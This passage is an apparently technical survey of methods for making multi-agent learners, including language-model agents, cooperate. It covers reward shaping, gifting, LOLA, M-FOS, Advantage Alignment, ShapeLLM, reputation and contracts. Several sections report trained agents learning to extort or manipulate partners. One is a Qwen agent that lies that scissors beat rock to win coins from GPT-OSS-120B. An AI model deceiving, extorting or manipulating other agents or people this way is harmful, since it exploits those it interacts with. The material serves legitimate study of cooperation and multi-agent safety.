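The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a Harvest variant in which a patch of apples never grows back once agents have picked it bare. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: return / equality | Cleanup: return / equality |
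|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |

A 45° target did little to raise the group's rewards. Equal rewards satisfy it whether everyone earns a lot or almost nothing, so it gives agents no reason to move away from mutual defection. The all-90° populations earned much more, but most of their agents worked for others while a few specialised in collecting the apples.

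McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity avoids this split. In HarvestPatch, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. This comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, while the uniform ones had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°. When both kinds of population averaged 45°, mixing changed little. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. The high average may explain much of the mixed populations' advantage.

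### Paying a partner to cooperate

An agent can change its partner's reward without a designer by transferring some of its own reward to the partner. In the common example, if the agent gives its partner g points each time the partner cooperates, with g between 1 and 2, both gain.

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) added an action that gives reward to another agent. This greatly improved learning in a game about a shared resource, although gifts affected learning in complicated ways. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts during training to steer self-interested agents towards the better of two stable outcomes.

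Temporary gifts can be enough to establish lasting cooperation, as the Stag Hunt shows. In that game, an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time, and a gift of 0.5 for cooperating lowers that threshold to one quarter. Once both agents cooperate, the gifts can stop, because each agent earns 4 points by cooperating and would earn only 3 by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting becomes the better choice again as soon as the gifts stop. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) found that when an outside planner made the payments, cooperation continued after they ended in some games but needed ongoing support in others.

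Agents have trouble learning to give through ordinary reinforcement learning. A gift costs the giver something now, while the receiver changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes that the giver's algorithm does not connect to the gift. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this with an algorithm called LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that sets payments based on what the agent observes and what the others do. Training repeats four steps:

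1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the payments it receives to its own reward.
2. Each receiver updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The last step requires the giver to differentiate through the receiver's update. If η stands for the parameters of the incentive function, θ′ for the receiver's updated policy and J for the giver's environmental reward, the chain rule gives

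dJ/dη = (dθ′/dη) · (dJ/dθ′)

The first factor is how the reward given to the receiver changed what it learned, and the second is how much that change is worth to the giver. With several receivers, the giver multiplies the two factors for each one and adds the results.

In the common example, a receiver that cooperates with probability q and is paid g for cooperating moves to q + 0.1(g − 1) after a gradient step of size 0.1. Raising g by one point therefore raises the next q by 0.1, which is worth 0.2 points to the giver at 2 points per unit of q. The increase costs the giver q points on average, because it pays only when its partner cooperates. If that cost counts in full, raising the payment looks unprofitable once q exceeds 0.2, because the calculation includes only the next update. Lasting cooperation at a payment just above 1 would still benefit the giver. Yang and colleagues list this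 as an open problem, since costs can drive payments to zero before their effect becomes measurable.

In the Escape Room, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which loses each of them 1 point. LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 with two players and 8 with three. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners that could give reward as a normal action succeeded in only some of the 20 runs. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner, and their total approached that of agents trained centrally on joint reward.

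Yang and colleagues proved that two agents using an idealised version of LIO reach mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and the practical version came close. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. Their game is the common example with 3 points subtracted from every payoff. In the common example, that outcome gives the pair 3 points in total. If the LIO agent gave its partner 1.1 of them, it would keep 1.9, and the partner would get barely more than from mutual defection. Agents cannot refuse these rewards, and the paper leaves open how to stop agents from using them to exploit others.

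### When the scale of rewards changes

A fixed incentive that works at one reward scale can fail at another. If every payoff in the common example were ten times larger, an agent would lose 10 points by cooperating, and an incentive of 1.5 points would no longer make up for the loss. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method that replaces fixed incentives with reward differences.

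An agent whose latest outcome was at least as good as it had predicted sends the value of its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds this reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several replies, only the lowest counts.

In the common example, a defector that repeatedly earns 3 against a cooperator sends the cooperator 3 and receives 0, so its reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 3. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay the same. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which choice is better.

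Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, in a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. During training, they made rewards rise steadily, decay, jump in steps or oscillate. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation when rewards rose, decayed or jumped, but dipped briefly when oscillating rewards came close to zero. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-agent coin game. With constant rewards in twelve-agent Harvest, DRIVE did slightly worse than an older method with fixed payments.

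Inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma even before the rewards changed. Altmann and colleagues used the weights that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, α = 5 and β = 0.05, but this β is far below the one third needed for cooperation in the matrix game. In the longer games, the penalty applied at every step while a reward gap lasted, so the penalties could add up even with a small weight.

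DRIVE depends on honest reports. A false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong, and a defector that withholds its reward may escape the penalty for a time. The reward changes in the tests also affected all agents in the same way.

### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small open language model from Google, by reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used four different rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalised the model for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. A mixed reward combined this penalty with the model's own payoff.

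The choice of reward affects how easily a partner can exploit the model. The utilitarian reward is the joint payoff, which favours cooperating with any partner, and the model trained on it always cooperated. The deontological penalty neither punishes nor rewards retaliation. If the model's own payoff is added and the penalty exceeds one point, the best choice in any single round is to copy the partner's previous move, as Tit-for-Tat does.

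Training with moral rewards also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other matrix games, and some of the learned strategies carried over.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the models generalise, and that the training ignored the reasoning behind their choices. The utilitarian model could also do well without comparing payoffs, by always cooperating, in any game where cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Testing it on a game where cooperating lowers the total would distinguish the two strategies. *MoralReason* proposes training on the reasoning itself, which moved models towards utilitarian and deontological choices but not towards virtue ethics.

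Supervised training is an alternative to reinforcement learning here. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices under a self-interested and a moral utility function in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce those choices. Both approaches need someone to assign numbers to the outcomes. The utilitarian reward also requires the other player's payoff, which is given in a matrix game but usually unknown when agents work for different users.

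### Who would adopt altered rewards?

Suppose two owners each choose between an ordinary agent and one altered to give its partner's payoff a weight above one half. Each owner gets 2 points if both choose altered agents and 1 if both choose ordinary ones. If only one chooses an altered agent, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 3. The owners therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as their agents did. A company that runs all the agents has good reason to share rewards among them because it collects the joint payoff, but separate owners would need some assurance that the others had done the same.

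Du and colleagues describe the kind of agent such owners would want, one that cooperates with like-minded partners and still resists exploitation. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff cannot provide this because it takes no account of how the partner behaves. Inequity aversion comes closer in the matrix game, where an agent with β = 0.5 that meets a constant defector learns to defect too, and then earns the same 1 point as an ordinary agent. In the larger games, however, Hughes and colleagues call their agents with the β penalty "quite exploitable", since cooperation required nearly everyone in the group to have it.

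Payments offer the clearest private benefit, since a payment between 1 and 2 points leaves both sides better off than mutual defection. But gifting and LIO don't require the giver to keep paying once its partner has changed, a problem that binding agreements are meant to solve. LIO also works only on a receiver that is still learning. A deployed language-model agent usually has fixed parameters, so adding a number to its reward has no effect. The payment would have to be something its user values, and the offer would have to appear in the agent's prompt or messages.

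## Can an agent learn to influence how its partners learn?

LIO agents give their partners rewards, which they choose by calculating how each reward will change the partner's next update. An agent can do the same kind of calculation for its ordinary moves, because these also affect what a partner learns. For example, a partner that loses points whenever it defects will learn to defect less. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this effect into account. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including one that would gain from cooperating.

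### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first of these methods, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

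Here Δθ₂ is the step that the partner will take next if it is an ordinary learner, and η is the size of that step. When the step is small, this value is close to V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The LOLA agent then moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, the mixed second derivative measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the partner's gradient, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's expected return. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which would let the agent adjust to the partner's step but not influence it.

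In a single round of the common example, the shaping term is zero. The partner's payoff is 1 + 2p − q, so its slope with respect to q is −1 for every p. The agent would gain two points per unit of q, but it cannot influence how the partner changes q, so it learns to defect like any other learner. With some other payoffs, LOLA pushes the agent further towards defection. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, the partner's slope is −1 − p. The partner then gives up cooperation faster the more the agent cooperates.

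Repeated play gives the agent some control, because it can respond to what the partner did. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after the partner has cooperated and with probability b after it has defected, while the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, the partner's average payoff in the common example is

1 + 2[b + (a − b)q] − q

The slope of the partner's payoff with respect to q is now 2(a − b) − 1, so the partner gains by cooperating when a exceeds b by more than one half.

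If a, b and q all start at 0.5, an ordinary learner lowers both a and b, with a slope of −0.5 for each, because it loses points by cooperating in either case. The mixed derivative is 2 for a and −2 for b, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent. With η at 0.2, the shaping term therefore adds 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 0.8 to the slope for a and subtracts 0.8 from the slope for b, giving 0.3 and −1.3. The agent becomes more cooperative towards a cooperator and less cooperative towards a defector, as in Tit-for-Tat. Once both agents respond this way, each one's ordinary gradient also points towards cooperation. However, the assumed step has to be large enough, because the slope for a stays negative when η is below 0.125.

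Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated game. They subtracted 3 points from each payoff in the common example, but all scores from this game are given here with those points added back. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played as Tit-for-Tat would with 81% probability and averaged 1.94 points per round, compared with 21% and 1.02 for pairs of ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figures fell to 66% and 1.83.

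In a further comparison, the researchers paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table gives the agent's own average payoff.

| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns ordinarily** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An owner therefore does better with LOLA whichever method the other owner chooses, whereas an owner who adopts altered rewards alone ends up worse off. A version of LOLA that anticipates a LOLA partner's update earned only 1.83 against LOLA, so adding another level of anticipation brought no gain.

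Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero points. Ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. When LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from observed moves, the share fell to about 60%.

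### Planning over many updates

LOLA looks only one step ahead, and it needs a model of the partner's learning rule and reward. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

This can be disastrous in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) used a version in which driving straight at a partner that swerves earns 1 point, and a collision costs both players 100. LOLA agents learned to drive straight so that the partner would learn to swerve. They averaged 0.94 against ordinary learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −86 each.

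Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the partner's learning as a second, slower game in which each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game. M-FOS chooses a policy before each episode based on what both agents did in the previous one, and the partner updates its own policy after each episode. A general-purpose optimiser adjusts M-FOS's rule for choosing policies to increase its total reward over 100 episodes. M-FOS needs no formula for the partner's update, and it can accept a loss now for gains many updates later.

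In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS used this foresight to exploit its partners. It averaged 2.49 points against an ordinary learner, which averaged 0.86. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. M-FOS began by playing Tit-for-Tat until its partner cooperated, then alternated between defecting outright and demanding an unequal share. The learner changed its policy in small steps, too slowly to keep up with these changes.

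The unequal share comes from a strategy called extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorting agent responds to its partner so that its own gain over mutual defection is always a fixed multiple of the partner's. In the common example with a multiple of 2, a partner that always cooperates receives 1.6 and the extorting agent 2.2. Any other policy would leave the partner with less than 1.6, so a partner that cares only about its own payoff always cooperates. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a partner that saw each new policy in advance and calculated its best reply. M-FOS learned something close to extortion and averaged 2.29.

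M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning 2.27 to LOLA's 0.91, but only when it was optimised with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. With a gradient-based optimiser, both agents earned about 2. Foerster and colleagues had named global search methods, such as genetic algorithms, as a possible threat to LOLA. Two M-FOS agents mostly arrived at Tit-for-Tat and earned 1.99 each after training first against ordinary learners and then increasingly against other M-FOS agents.

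### Changing what the partner finds worthwhile

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a way to shape a partner with less computation. They assume that the partner estimates a value for each action and chooses higher-valued actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the value. If the partner values cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, it cooperates with probability 0.27. If the agent rewards cooperation in later rounds and so raises the partner's value for cooperation to 3, this probability rises to 0.73. The agent can estimate the effect from games already played, without simulating the partner's updates.

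In a Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA needed 2 hours of training, while POLA, a refinement of LOLA introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), needed 8. On larger grids, up to 6 by 6, where retaliating takes several moves, LOQA agents from every run met a strict standard for cooperating with each other and resisting an agent that always defects. No POLA or M-FOS agents met that standard on any grid larger than 3 by 3. LOQA cannot shape a partner that does not choose actions according to its own value estimates.

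Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduces shaping to a change in one number. Many reinforcement learning algorithms weight each action by its advantage, which is how much better the result was than the agent expected. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁(t) in round t with

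A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

The sum runs over all earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. S(t) is positive if the agent has recently done better than it expected, and A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round. The agent reinforces actions that help its partner if its recent experiences were good, and actions that hurt its partner if they were bad.

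Suppose both agents in the common example cooperate half the time, so each expects 1.5 points per round, and let β = 2 and γ = 0.9. Averaged over the partner's moves, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. The calculation below leaves out the effect on later rounds.

- **After mutual cooperation.** The agent got 2 points in the only previous round, an advantage of +0.5, so S is 0.45. The weight on cooperating is −0.5 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.31, and cooperation becomes more likely.
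- **After exploitation.** The agent cooperated, its partner defected, and the agent got 0, an advantage of −1.5. S is −1.35, and the weight on cooperating is −0.5 − 2.43 = −2.93. Cooperation becomes much less likely.

With β = 1, the first weight would be slightly negative and the agent would still drift towards defection, at least until it had a longer record of good rounds.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA rely on similar products of the two agents' advantages. They also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb a stable outcome. But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the term does not move agents away from it.

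Advantage Alignment also worked in a larger group, a seven-player shared-apple game in which five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. The agent scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. This score came from the best of ten training runs, so it is better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how it usually performs.

### Training language models to reciprocate

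The computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment and tested it in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt did not name the game, and it labelled the actions A and B. The second was Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each player values each category at 1 or 10 points per item, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many items they want from each category. If their claims exceed the supply, each receives a share in proportion to its claim.

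Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message before both make their claims, and the hands and claims become public after the round. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other can take all ten coins for 100 points, an average of 50 per player. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both gain from honesty and restraint if their partner reciprocates.

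Ordinary training made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families selfish in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better before they collapsed, while Llama and Gemma models went straight to selfish play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

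Piche and colleagues made two changes so that Advantage Alignment would work with language models. The first is a new way of estimating advantages, the group baseline, which compares complete games that start from the same random seed and so deal the same hands. If an agent scores 30, 40, 40 and 50 points in four such games, its advantage in the last is 50 minus the average of the other three, or 13.3. Researchers often train a separate network to predict an agent's expected score instead, but such networks have been unreliable for language models, and sampling many continuations from every point in a conversation takes too much computation.

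The second change is a buffer of past agents. In half of the training games, the model plays an earlier version of itself, so it cannot specialise in beating its latest self. Training alters only a small set of added weights, so storing many versions takes little space.

The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs.

| First agent / second agent | First | Second |
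|---|---|---|
| Selfish / selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards / summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards / selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment / summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards came close to the maximum together, but against a selfish partner they got 17.5 points to its 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned less together, 41.6 points, but lost little to selfish partners. Results were similar in Split No-Comm, where two Advantage Alignment agents scored 109.8, two selfish agents scored 82.5, and an Advantage Alignment agent scored 82.0 against a selfish partner's 86.5. Telling the untrained model to play Tit-for-Tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the two splitting games.

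These averages include some failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in selfish play. If those two scored 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The failures may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents appear to exploit the agents trained on summed rewards. If agents from the two failed runs scored as well against them as ordinary selfish agents do, those from the other six earned about 43 points, and their partners earned about the same.

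The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, and ran each version three times. The scores are averages for agents playing themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No shaping term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

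Without the shaping term, agents became selfish in every run, so varied partners and better estimates are not enough by themselves. The buffer was essential only in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline was essential only in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make the scores noisier. The baseline makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random events.

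The shaping strength, β, also has to be chosen carefully. The agents turn selfish if β is too small, and if it is too large, they can increase the product of the two advantages by making their own results worse. Piche and colleagues chose a different β for each game. When they applied the Trust-and-Split settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, without retuning, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps, as the outputs became more random and then malformed. The method has therefore succeeded in only one model family so far.

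A separate experiment tested how well fixed agents withstand a partner that trains against them. A Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters was trained only to raise its own score. After about 50 training steps, it learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. When the partner was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to exploit it and ended up cooperating.

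### Teaching a language model to exploit a learner

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which replaced M-FOS's two-level design with a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. ShapeLLM instead keeps its memory in the prompt, as the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome.

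Two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, play five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, sees only the last pair of moves and updates its parameters after each episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five episodes, to increase its total reward, so it can learn which of its moves change the partner in ways that raise that reward.

Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 point each. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points and its partner earned 0.10. The partner had learned to keep cooperating even though the shaper almost always defected. This is worse for the partner than extortion, under which cooperating at least earns it more than defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The partner may have failed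 to escape because it had almost stopped trying defection and so never learned that defecting would earn it more.

The shaper also took 0.99 points per round from its partner in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, and forced it to swerve in Chicken. Partners that started out less cooperative did only slightly better, earning 0.07 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.01 for the most cooperative ones. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier moves did not have the same effect, so the advantage came from training over several of the partner's updates.

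The same algorithm can help a partner when doing so serves the shaper's interests. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of runs between ordinary learners ended with both hunting alone, for an average of 1.30 points. With a shaper, every run ended in joint hunting and both agents earned 3.96. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, all runs ended in mutual cooperation. They had also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

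All of these results come from one small model that chose between two single-token actions. Agents that can also negotiate or lie might shape each other's learning differently.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

ShapeLLM's partner changes its parameters during the interaction, whereas deployed language models normally adapt only to what is in their prompt, which is called in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether this fast adaptation could replace the partner's parameter updates, so that agents would learn to cooperate without a special shaping algorithm.

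The agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, trained in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves. In this setup, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their partner was.

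To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise each one and settle on the best reply within a single game.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because its partner could be relied on to adapt to an unfair demand.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their parameters.

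The arithmetic of extortion helps to explain the last stage. If each agent insists on gaining twice as much over mutual defection as the other, both demands can be met only when each agent receives the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so neither gains anything. Each agent's partner still rewards cooperation, though unfairly, so the agent does best by giving in. When both give in, they move towards mutual cooperation.

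Agents trained against both learners and fixed strategies learned to cooperate under two algorithms, a standard one and one that predicts how the game will continue and chooses moves accordingly. In the third stage, however, some pairs trained with the standard algorithm went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit language models, which already learn in context, but adaptation alone does not make these models cooperate. In Liu and colleagues' study of small open models, the models usually cooperated less when they could see a longer history.

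### A safety method or a tool for exploitation?

The same shaping algorithm can lead to exploitation or cooperation, depending on the agent's reward and training partner. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when trained against ordinary learners and to reciprocate when trained against another M-FOS agent. Shaping is safer when every agent can do it than when only one can, but an owner who wants an advantage has a reason to train against ordinary learners.

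Measuring only joint reward can miss harm to one of the agents. In Lu and colleagues' Coin Game results, M-FOS earned 44.3 points while the ordinary learner it played with lost 24.6. Their total of 19.6 was still higher than the 8.5 earned by two ordinary learners, who got 4.25 each. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that M-FOS guides an ordinary learner towards "socially optimal cooperation" in this game, and the learner did take more coins of its own colour. A safety test therefore has to compare each agent's score with what that agent would have earned without the shaper.

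Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that strangers could manipulate agents in this way if the agents continue to train on their interactions. Freezing an agent's parameters prevents manipulation through training, but the agent that Weis and colleagues froze could still be extorted. It always looked for the best reply within the game, and the best reply to extortion is to give in.

A reciprocating agent is harder to exploit because it refuses an unfair share even when it loses points by refusing. In the common example, a Tit-for-Tat player can never fall more than 3 points behind its partner, the gap left by one unanswered defection, however many rounds they play. Similarly, a selfish learner did best by cooperating when it faced fixed Advantage Alignment agents. But that learner was an ordinary one and started from the same small model as the agents it faced. A stronger model, or one trained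 by global search as M-FOS was against LOLA, would be a harder test.

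## Do repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts produce cooperation?

Altered rewards and opponent shaping depend on how owners train their agents, and an owner can train a selfish agent instead. Four other mechanisms leave the agents selfish but change the game so that an agent earns more by cooperating. Agents can meet the same partner again, look up a stranger's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that sets payments.

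### The four mechanisms in the common example

Repetition allows direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats its partner as the partner has treated it. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both agents play Grim Trigger. If neither ever defects, each expects 2/(1 − δ) points in total. An agent that defects now gets 3 points once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. With δ at 0.8, cooperation yields 10 points and defection 7.

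Repetition can produce cooperation only if the agents don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, both will defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When partners change every round, no agent can repay a partner directly, so cooperation needs indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those that have helped others. If every agent can look up its next partner's record and defects against known defectors, a defector again gains one point now and loses one in each later round, so the threshold is still one half.

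The contents of a reputation record matter. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) distinguishes reputation rules by the information they use. A first-order rule uses only the agent's own actions. A second-order rule also uses the partner's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the agent's own reputation and the wider context.

Suppose agent B defects on an innocent partner, and agent C then punishes B by defecting on it. Under a first-order rule, B and C now have equally bad records, so others will defect on C too, and C has reason not to punish anyone. Under a higher-order rule called Standing, an agent loses its good reputation only by defecting on a partner that has one, so C keeps its own.

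Standing works as long as everyone agrees on who has a good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, who found that well-known reputation rules can become unstable when agents have private, error-prone information. For example, if C believes that B is a defector and D does not, D will count C's punishment of B as an offence.

Agents may delegate their decision to a mediator, a third party that follows a publicly known plan. In the common example, the plan can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone.

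| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An agent that delegates earns as much as a defector if its partner does not delegate, and one point more if its partner does.

A contract is a binding agreement on payments that depend on what the agents do. For example, it could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5 points.

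| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

With the contract, each agent earns more by cooperating whatever its partner does, and the same is true for any payment above 1. Without the contract, both agents would defect and get 1 each, so both have reason to sign. Unlike a voluntary gift, the payment is fixed before play, and an agent cannot withhold it afterwards.

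### Results with reinforcement learners

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) introduced contracts of this kind to MARL in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and every other agent can veto it. They proved that, if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that holds from every point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out.

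The guarantee holds only if a single agent may propose, and that agent can take the whole gain. In the common example, the proposer can add a signing fee of 1 point. Its partner then gets 2 − 1 = 1 point, the same as it would get by refusing, and the proposer gets 3.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Under the contract in Harvest, an agent lost reward for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. In Cleanup, an agent gained reward for each piece of waste it removed from the river. The other three games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and Emergency Merge, in which an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, and each car loses 1.

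Emergency Merge shows why payments can be necessary. The total reward is highest when the cars give way to the ambulance, but giving way only delays them. They therefore have no reason to accept a plan that coordinates the driving without paying them. The contract let the ambulance pay the cars that were behind it when it merged.

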